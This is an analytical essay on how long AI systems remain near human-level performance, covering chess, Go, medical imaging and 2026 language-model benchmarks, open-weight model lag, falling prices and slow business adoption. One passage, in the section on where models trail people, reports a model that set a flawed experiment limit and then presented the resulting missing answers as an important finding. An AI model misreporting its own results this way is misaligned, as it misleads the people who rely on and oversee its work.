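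Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the back of the eye. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Aysja Johnson compares programs with the average of 14 eye doctors, who caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. The first program, in 1996, caught 88% and cleared 84%. In 2016 a Google program caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. Johnson says AI took about ten years to cross the human range, but these two programs are 20 years apart.

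The start date is also doubtful because results from different studies are hard to compare. A 2007 program caught 86% of cases and cleared 77% of healthy eyes, both lower than the 1996 program's rates. AI probably didn't get worse at this over the decade, so the tests must have differed. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* warns that differences in patients, cameras and reference diagnoses make comparisons between studies unreliable.

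The answer also depends on which doctors define the top of the human range. Medical Xpress (2019) described a study in which a Google algorithm was significantly more accurate than general eye doctors. Retina specialists were about as accurate as the algorithm, and became more accurate than it once they could see its output. Retinal Physician also cites a test of seven algorithms on the same images, from nearly 24,000 US veterans. Most did no better than human graders, and the weakest caught only 51% of cases. So one excellent program in 2016 didn't show that screening software in general had passed the human range.

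### "As soon as AI can do X at all"

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same history about how long AI stays near human level, as they did when they argued in the comments on *The Problem*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2025. The essay came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Rob Bensinger wrote most of it, and Yudkowsky was one of its reviewers. *The Problem* said that AI vastly outstrips every human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards, and that this pattern was too common to need much comment.

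Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that this seemed false for Go, chess, mathematics, essays, computer code, recognising a dog in a picture and buying things online. He added that Go could fit only if the task were defined as beating one of the top 1,000 professionals.

A commenter who agreed with the essay's basic point and discussed how to rewrite the passage admitted that it was hyperbole. They counted about 8 years for Go and about 40 for chess. The Go figure starts in 2009, when programs that chose moves by playing out many simulated games had reached strong amateur level. MIRI says elsewhere in the essay that Go programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Crossing the human range in Go therefore took more than 30 years starting from beginner level, about 8 from strong amateur level and about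 one from weak professional level.

Ignoring everything below the average player changes the estimate less for chess, where the crossing still took about 21 years. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the top program on a Swedish rating list in 1984 was rated 1631, a little above the average player, and by 2005 a program on an ordinary computer had passed the best human players.

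The commenter then argued that the essay was right about narrowly defined tasks. Suppose an employer needs photographs sorted with an error rate below 10%, and skilled people manage about 5%. AlexNet can't do this job. GoogLeNet or its successor can, and it is faster and cheaper than a person and never gets tired. The employer goes almost overnight from needing a person to clearly preferring the machine.

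This is true, but it would be true of any steady improvement. Timing AI from a pass mark near the top of the human range leaves out most of that range. GoogLeNet also still made more mistakes than the trained person, so its vast advantage over people was in speed and cost. The argument explains why one employer might switch suddenly, but the length of the near-human range depends on how long AI takes to get from the least demanding employer's pass mark to the most demanding one's, which the argument doesn't show.

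The commenter suggested a weaker claim, that once AI can compete with human professionals at a task, within a handful of years people usually can't compete with it. Greenblatt thought this was reasonable. Go fits the claim, and so does no-limit poker, where a program roughly tied with professionals in 2015 and its successor easily beat four of them in 2017. Chess probably doesn't fit, because at its average pace of improvement, going from professional level to Rybka's rating of 2902 would have taken about 16 years. The eye disease programs don't fit either, if we accept Johnson's dates. These few, mixed cases support "sometimes" rather than "usually".

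How far AI gets ahead after passing the human range also varies. By July 2020 the best chess program had an Elo rating of 3558, which implies that the best human player ever would score about 2% against it. The gap is much smaller in Go. Lantz's *Go Lives* describes a match between the top player, Shin Jinseo, and KataGo, a program far stronger than any person. Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start, and won two games out of three.

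### What carries over to language models

MIRI also points out that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, went from knowing nothing about Go to far above any human in three days. That was the training time for one program, after decades of research had shown how to build it, so it doesn't conflict with the 30 years. For language models, the research time is the better guide to how long the near-human period lasts, as long as each new model is only somewhat better than the last. But if researchers found a much better design, a single training run could take a model through most of the human range, as Yudkowsky expected.

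AlphaGo Zero could improve so quickly because it learned through self-play, in which a program plays against a copy of itself. FAR AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) explains that this gives the program steadily harder challenges. A human beginner who played only world champions would make no progress, but a copy is always at the program's own level, even after the program surpasses the best people. Language models start by learning from human writing, and no rule determines which of two essays is better. Developers can get closer to self-play in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers. Language models will therefore probably surpass the human range sooner on those tasks than on ones that only people can judge.

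People may disagree about what a result means even when there is a clear winner. After AlphaStar's first victories, many observers complained that it had won by controlling its armies faster and more accurately than any person could. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks they were mostly right, but that a fair comparison is harder than it looks. A fair comparison is harder still for office work, which has no agreed score.

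Investment is another large difference. If the computers available to chess programmers became a hundred times faster every decade, they became about six billion times faster over 49 years. AI developers now get the same increase in just under ten years, at the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate. The true equivalent is longer, because effective compute includes software improvements, and chess software improved too. The human range in office work also need not be as wide as the one in chess. But it would be a mistake to expect language models to take 50 years because chess programs did.

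The choice of cases matters too. Four of the six tasks in the table are games, which researchers like to study because they have clear rules and strong human players. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* began from a request to look at skills where machines had already surpassed people, which leaves out every task where AI entered the human range and stayed there. Text summarisation, one of its own examples, shows the problem, because programs reached beginner level in 2005 and average level in 2019 but were still unreliable when the study appeared.

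This also makes recent crossings look quicker than they are. If AI entered the human range on a task in 2012, a list of finished crossings compiled in 2020 could include that task only if the crossing took eight years or less. ImageNet did take three years, but the fall from 49 years to 3 in the table is poor evidence that crossings in general are speeding up.

None of these programs could help with AI research the way language models can, so these cases could not have shown progress speeding up partway through the human range.

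## How long have language models been near human level, and why?

By December 2026, language models had been near human level for two to six and a half years, depending on which model counts as the first to reach it. They have already passed the best people on some tasks but still do worse than an ordinary employee on others.

### Dating the entry

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020. It wrote fluent paragraphs on almost any subject, but it became incoherent too often for most paid work. GPT-4, released in March 2023, did a passable job of many short office tasks. Yudkowsky wrote in 2025 that AI had arguably reached the village-idiot level only with GPT-4o (May 2024) or o1 (December 2024). OpenAI called o1 its first "reasoning" model because it works through a problem at length before answering.

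| First model in the range | Released | Years to December 2026 | Growth in effective compute since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 6.5 | about 3 million-fold |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.7 | about 5,000-fold |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 2.6 | about 400-fold |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.0 | 100-fold |

The last column assumes that effective compute grew tenfold a year throughout, the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate.

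For general office work, GPT-4 seems the best starting point for counting how long models have been near human level. A person who wrote as well as GPT-3 but became incoherent as often would not be competent at much. Starting from o1 leaves out almost two years in which people were already using models for real work. No single date suits every task, though, since GPT-4 was decent at writing but very limited at programming.

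All four dates are hard to reconcile with a passage through the human range that takes weeks. Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein, partly out of "youthful idealism", and confirmed that he meant the time AI needs to get from one to the other. He added that this was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. In his debate with Hanson, however, he had defined "fast" as weeks or hours.

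### Mathematics

Language models were poor at competition mathematics until the reasoning models of late 2024. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored high enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by solving five of the six problems.

In the same month, the best model scored only about 5% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. AI could win a medal at school level but was still far from solving problems that take a professional mathematician real effort. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that 14 months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch declared the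 tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models from each other.

Two months later, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's maintainers certified it as correct the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

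Counting from o1, AI took just under two years to go from the lower part of the human range in mathematics to a result that no one had found in 167 years. These results test only the ability to prove things, and mathematicians also have to decide which questions deserve a proof.

### Novel puzzles

Solving the ARC-AGI tests requires working out an unfamiliar rule from very little evidence, so memorised facts should help less than they do in an exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score on the first set was near the bottom of the human range.

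The second set, ARC-AGI-2, was much harder for AI. OpenAI's o3 solved 3% of it (Chollet and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to scores from the test's organisers quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small interactive environments. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using a test setup specially adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Because the software around a model can change its score by 30 points, it is hard to date when AI moved beyond the human range. People can solve every environment, but that doesn't mean any one person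 can solve them all, so a score of 79% might already beat the average person. Either way, AI went from under 1% to somewhere in the human range within eight months.

### Software

The evaluation group METR measures progress at software by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure with their METR colleagues. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, and looked for the length at which each model succeeded half the time. A simple curve of this kind is

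p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance is one half.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the horizons of some well-known models.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
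| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon's doubling time was about six months between GPT-4 and o1, under four months from o1 to GPT-5, and about three months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. Marcus reports in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of 16 hours later in 2026.

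METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

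The individual horizons are very uncertain. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the range is so wide because the model had solved most of the tasks, leaving few that could show its limit. Long tasks are also expensive to give to people. In its January revision of the test, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that decided most comparisons in 2025.

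The pace of progress is more certain than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans included. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The estimates could still be biased, because METR may have given the harder tasks to better programmers, who would finish sooner and make the longest tasks look shorter than they are.

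Another problem is that equal multiples of human time don't add equal difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the tenfold rise in time horizon from GPT-4 to o1 fell in the range where difficulty hardly changes, while the eighteenfold rise from o1 to Opus 4.6 took less time even though it fell in the range where difficulty climbs. Correcting for this makes the recent acceleration look larger.

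### From test tasks to real ones

Some critics doubt that the time horizon measures anything useful about work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks differ from real ones: a computer can score every task, no task involves dealing with anyone else, and few have serious consequences for a single mistake. Marcus objects to measuring the horizon at a 50% success rate, which is too low for work that has to be reliable.

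How much that matters depends on b in the formula. Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours at 50% success and, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about 4 hours at 80%. These figures imply that b is about 1. If the curve keeps that shape, the horizon falls to about 50 minutes at 95% success and 10 minutes at 99%. The last two numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has good data at those success rates. But they show how a model that can often do two days' work might still need checking on a ten-minute job.

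Records from inside the AI companies support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents (models that carry out multi-step work on a computer) finish its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the same curve through the middle of each band gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from roughly 13 minutes to 16. Those 80% estimates extend the curve well below the shortest tasks in the figures, but Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI after adjusting for faulty tasks, and 9 minutes for Google. Models seem to be improving much faster at completing hard tasks some of the time than at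 completing easy ones almost every time.

Naam concludes that METR's charts greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He is probably right about the level of ability, but part of the gap between METR's results and those at work comes from whose time is measured. A researcher who knows the company's code may need only a tenth of the time that a skilled outsider would, so a task that takes 16 minutes at OpenAI could count as two or three hours on METR's test. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that they have been handing over more complex ones. That would make the agents seem to improve more slowly than they do.

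### Research

Models have passed the best people on at least one part of AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts.

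The best models' efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, they were about a quarter as efficient as the best experts that December, matched them around the middle of 2026 and were more than twice as efficient by October. They crossed most of the upper part of the human range in well under a year.

METR got a less impressive result when it asked slightly older models to speed up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes, and each further 1% had recently cost roughly $2,500. With up to $10,000 to spend per attempt, GPT-5 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%. The agents were better value than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. This fits the earlier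 comparison, in which AI agents beat experts when given two hours but lost to them when given 32 hours.

### Where models still trail people

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks from Epoch AI's staff, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the work by the standards for employees. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

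The mistakes are more informative than the score. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment, set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, so the test leaves out something that AI had mastered. When Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, none of the six met the employee standard, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

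AI agents show the same weakness in freelance work, but they are improving much faster there. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the share that the best agent completed to a professional standard rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months. People still rejected about five projects in six, though that is already well below the failure rate of over 95% that MIT FutureTech gave in April 2026.

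Models do worst on tasks where someone has to judge whether the work was worth doing. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They did choose experiments better than experts in *TasteVal*, but those experiments help to reach a measurable result, while the value of a new evaluation depends on the question it is meant to answer.

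Reliability remains a problem even where the goal is clear. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra brilliant at extremely hard problems and surprisingly bad at working out what the user wanted.

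Perhaps the most basic gap is that models don't learn a job by doing it. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one, who has also never played. His human editors got very good by noticing many small things over months, but a model loses what it has picked up about his taste when the session ends. In 2026, Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"* still compared the leading models to a consultant you can hire only once, who reads the previous consultant's notes, does a limited amount of work and then leaves.

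Greenblatt replied to Patel that the difference is one of degree. People learn on the job by noticing when something went well and adjusting, and developers could train a model in much the same way. Models are worse at telling whether they have done well, and they learn less from each example. They are improving at both, and Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people do.

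### Imitating people

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, thinks that training on human writing explains both why language models rose quickly to roughly human level and why they have stayed there for years. Developers can collect enough text from the internet to train a model to imitate an ordinary person, but collecting enough to imitate a brilliant one is much harder, so progress slows. On this view, the village idiot and Einstein could still be very close in intelligence, and language models are taking a long time to get from one to the other only because of how they are trained.

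Greenblatt answered that measured progress has not slowed at human level. Time horizons rose steadily while developers were scaling up the first stage of training, and they rose at least as fast after GPT-4. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he estimated that they doubled about every 210 days over the long run, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025.

Ruthenis said he meant a different slowdown. Within one training run, a model goes from random numbers to roughly human ability in months, and the developers only have to supply computing power. Each further improvement requires new research. In the FOOM scenario, the same process would have continued past human level to superintelligence. Greenblatt replied that ability has kept rising by a roughly constant amount each time developers multiply the computing power by the same factor. Another commenter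 thought the two men agreed about the facts but were looking at different stretches of time.

That seems right, and Greenblatt's stretch is the one that matters for how long AI stays near human level. As with AlphaGo Zero, the short training run depends on decades of earlier research. Ruthenis explains well why no single run has gone straight through the human range. But if research improved models at the same pace before and after they entered that range, imitation can't be what has kept them there for years.

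Results from 2026 make the case for a general slowdown even weaker. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year by the start of 2026, compared with threefold before 2024. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz discusses a METR investigation which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own help with research. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that instead attributes much of it to higher spending and other inputs.

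A narrower form of the imitation argument has held up well, however. Once a model has learned what human writing can teach it, developers need another way to tell good work from bad. In mathematics a computer can check the proof, and nobody had ever written a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to imitate. Graphic design and research planning have no such checker, and using AI as the judge doesn't solve this yet. When the Remote Labor Index team tried it, the AI judge's score for GPT-5.5 was almost three times too high, partly because finding faults in a design means inspecting the files in professional software, which agents are bad at. Models have passed people in the order this version of the argument would lead us to expect, with proofs first and taste last.

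### Knowledge in place of reasoning

Another explanation is that performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge. A model that has read far more than any person can match people at many tasks while being worse at thinking. Adding knowledge raises performance more slowly than adding intelligence would, so AI could take years to move through the human range even if Einstein and the village idiot are close together in intelligence.

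This view is much less convincing now that a model solves 95.8% of ARC-AGI-2. It was reasonable in early 2025, when o3 solved 3%. Knowledge of the world shouldn't help much with those puzzles or with the unfamiliar environments in ARC-AGI-3. Models have also improved at strategy games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

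None of this shows that models learn as efficiently as people. Developers may have trained them on huge numbers of similar puzzles, and a person still improves more from a thousand games of chess or Go than a program does, though researchers have had little reason to make programs learn from fewer games, because a program can easily play itself many more times. If models do need far more examples than people, that would explain why they can't learn a job in a few weeks. So the knowledge explanation still plausibly accounts for models' weak learning, even though it now seems less likely to explain their weak reasoning.

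### A wider range than expected

The simplest explanation is that the human range is wide, as it turned out to be in chess. Effective compute has grown about 5,000-fold since GPT-4, and models still can't do every ordinary office task. A comparison of brains might have suggested that crossing the human range would take very little extra computing power, since humans have about four times as many neurons as chimpanzees and people differ from each other much less than that. Neurons and computing power aren't the same unit, but no sensible conversion would turn a factor of four into a factor of 5,000.

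Mathematics also has many distinct levels between a weak student and a great mathematician. In July 2025, models were at the level of Olympiad gold medallists but could solve hardly any of FrontierMath's hardest problems, which shows that the range of human mathematical ability is wide.

Other results from 2026 point the opposite way. Models went from under 1% to 79% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 in eight months, and from a quarter of the best experts' efficiency to more than double it on *TasteVal* in about ten months. These crossings look more like the one on ImageNet than the one in chess, but computing power now grows much faster, so any range would take fewer months to cross.

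AI can stay near human level for years even if it crosses the human range on each ability quickly, because it enters that range at different times for different abilities. Suppose there are ten abilities, AI enters the human range on a new one every six months, and each crossing takes two years. AI then enters the range on the last ability after four and a half years and leaves it after six and a half. So the long stay near human level since GPT-3 doesn't require a wide human range on any one task. This explanation fits the evidence of 2026 better than a single width for all abilities, since AI had passed the human range on Olympiad problems before it could reliably lay out a chart.

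### Not yet general

Ruthenis also doubts that the real crossing of human level has begun. If language models work differently from human minds and lack some essential part of general intelligence, their years near that level are weak evidence about a system that has it. He still expects something like Yudkowsky's original picture once such a system exists. Yudkowsky had allowed for this possibility in 2021.

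A claim about a system nobody has built is hard to test, but in 2025 Ruthenis also made predictions about language models. He expected that training on tasks whose results are easy to check would not meaningfully improve performance on other tasks. He also expected that getting agents to handle longer tasks would take steeply, perhaps exponentially, growing amounts of computing power.

The second prediction looks wrong so far. Time horizons and effective compute have both been growing about tenfold a year. If each extra hour of task length had required multiplying compute, horizons would instead have grown by a fixed number of hours a year. The first prediction has held up somewhat better. Models remain weak at Epoch's tasks and at designing evaluations, but their success on freelance projects, as judged by people, rose sixfold in eight months. Some of what models learn from checkable tasks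 is probably carrying over slowly to other work. Developers may also simply be training on more kinds of work.

Learning on the job is now the best candidate for the missing part, because it is a specific ability that people have and current models mostly lack. Patel expects a large jump in the value of AI once developers solve it, since every copy of a model could share what the others had learned, and one system would in effect learn every job at once. That could end the near-human period suddenly after years of steady progress. But he expects some warning, because companies have good reason to release a clumsy early version before they have one that learns as people do.

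## Could systems that have been near human level for years visibly lag behind?

Older systems already lag visibly behind. When a developer leaves a model unchanged, newer ones overtake it within months. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 scored 158 three years later.

Language models as a group have not fallen behind, because the models that overtook GPT-4 are language models too. The group will fall behind only if a different kind of system overtakes all of them. The models most people use could also fall far behind if one company's best model became much better than the rest and few people had access to it.

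### Open-weight models

The best evidence on lag comes from open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Nobody can recall the copies or make their owners upgrade, so some will probably stay in use for years.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag has grown by a day every day since.

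Other estimates use different tests. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits a trend to METR's time horizons. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of Epoch's own estimates.

| Estimate | What it measures | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, most of 2025 | General ability | 6–10 |
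| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | about 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | General ability | 4–7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber security | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 |

The institute's figures show the gap narrowing, but Epoch's show it widening slightly, so there is no clear trend. Most of the estimates probably make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the test questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can train on public questions, intentionally or not. Raschka puts an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, 95 days behind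 at release, but Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months because he expected it to do worse in practice than on tests.

The lag is also longer for anyone with ordinary equipment. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla's setup for running Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

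Open-weight developers may also find it harder to keep up. Some train their models partly on the answers of closed models, a method called distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that American companies have made this harder and that the US government has tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese firms. According to the article, the lag could grow to nine months.

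Even a constant lag in months can mean a growing difference in ability. Mozilla puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones and calculates that closed models can therefore handle tasks 1.74 times as long. This assumes the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every five and a half months. If it doubles every three months, as it did in early 2026, the same lag means closed models can handle tasks almost 2.8 times as long.

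### How long did GPT-5 stay competitive?

Epoch's index has enough dated scores to follow one model from its release.

| Date | Model released | Score | Days after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 103 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 151.6 | 256 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 158.2 | 259 |

A rival model passed GPT-5 within three and a half months, and a model that anyone could download passed it within eight and a half. The second figure is uncertain because another open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, may already have been as good as GPT-5 in January 2026. It scored 148.2, but Epoch's range for that score runs from about 145 to 155.

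Eight and a half months is about twice Epoch's average lag, partly because the two figures measure different things. Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5, and the first closed model in the table to reach Kimi's score, Gemini 3 Pro, was only five months old when Kimi came out. A closed model can therefore stay ahead of every open one for much longer than the usual lag figures suggest.

Other models seem to have passed Claude Fable 5 sooner. It set a record on the index Raschka uses on 9 June 2026. Fable 5.1 had passed it by 1 September, 84 days after the record, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had by 4 November, 148 days after the record. The two indexes use different tests, so this is only weak evidence that models now fall behind faster.

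### Falling prices

A model can also become uncompetitive because others do the same work more cheaply. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The price fell about 13-fold a year. One OpenAI model from January 2025 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later another could do it for 0.04 cents. This drop of more than 700-fold is an extreme case, since the average rate would give a drop of about 47-fold over 18 months.

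Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, dropping by 66% in a typical quarter, compared with 32% two years later. A company that never cut its price would be charging about three times the going rate after three months. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors arrive.

One reader of the article pointed out that some of the fall in price may come from subsidies, because AI companies sell at a loss. Another noted that the cost of a finished job includes failed attempts and the person who checks the result. Suppose a job needs $1 of AI and $10 of a person's time for checking. If the AI becomes 13 times cheaper, the cost of the whole job falls only about 8%, from $11 to $10.08. An employer might then care much more about whether a new model makes fewer mistakes than about its price.

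For many jobs, though, people are happy to use a model that is behind the best ones. Mozilla says that either an open or a closed model works for tasks under eight hours. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight. But closed models took 96% of the revenue there in mid-2025, so customers pay a lot for the best models when they need them.

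### What outsiders can't see

All these lags are between models that the public knows about. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company keeps a model private for four months before releasing it, an open-weight model that seems three months behind is seven months behind the best existing AI.

A company can also announce a model without letting most people use it. In April 2026, Anthropic had given only about 50 companies access to Claude Mythos. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #166*, the White House was in effect blocking a plan to extend access to about 120, partly because it worried that the government would not get enough use of the model. People without access could read Mythos's test results but had to keep using weaker models.

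Public tests can show a gap between two models only until both score near the maximum. Test settings can also hide a gap. Moonshot ran Kimi K3 at maximum effort in all its published results, and the model typically used far more computation than its American rivals do on similar tests. How large a gap looks also depends on the scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8% lower than Claude Fable 5.2 on Raschka's index and 28% lower on the one Tom's Hardware quotes.

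Prices give a rougher signal. If a company sharply cuts the price of a model that was its best a few months ago, it probably has a better model or expects a rival to have one. But the lower price could also be a subsidy, and a company that keeps its new model secret has no reason to cut the price of the old one. The release of a new model is the clearest signal because customers can then try both models on their own work, though someone who only uses them to write short letters may never notice a difference.

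### Why hasn't AI had a bigger effect on business?

AI's economic effect has lagged further behind than its test scores have. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which only 37% of 1,719 respondents, from 97 countries, said that AI added to their operating profit. This figure doesn't measure how much AI added, so the total effect could be small even among that 37%. The article blames firms that bought AI tools without changing how they work, and compares them with factories that took years to reorganise around electricity.

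In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) similarly think that AI will transform society, but that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will. They reject the idea that superintelligence would simply remove these obstacles.

An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives examples from fields where mistakes can be dangerous. Prediction software in these fields mostly uses simple statistical methods, and none of it uses the designs behind language models. One reason for this caution is that complex models are hard to test for every situation that might arise. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed highly accurate when the company tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

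That example doesn't fit their argument perfectly, since hospitals did adopt the tool and it failed because it wasn't good enough at the job. Perhaps businesses are slow to use AI mainly because it still lacks abilities they need. The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted by Gilbane Advisor's *Single-player AIs, Negotiating data access, AAF, ontology* (2026), calls AI "a single-player technology". One person works with one AI or directs many agents, while organisations depend on people working together. Models also can't learn a job over several months, and they often misjudge what the user wanted.

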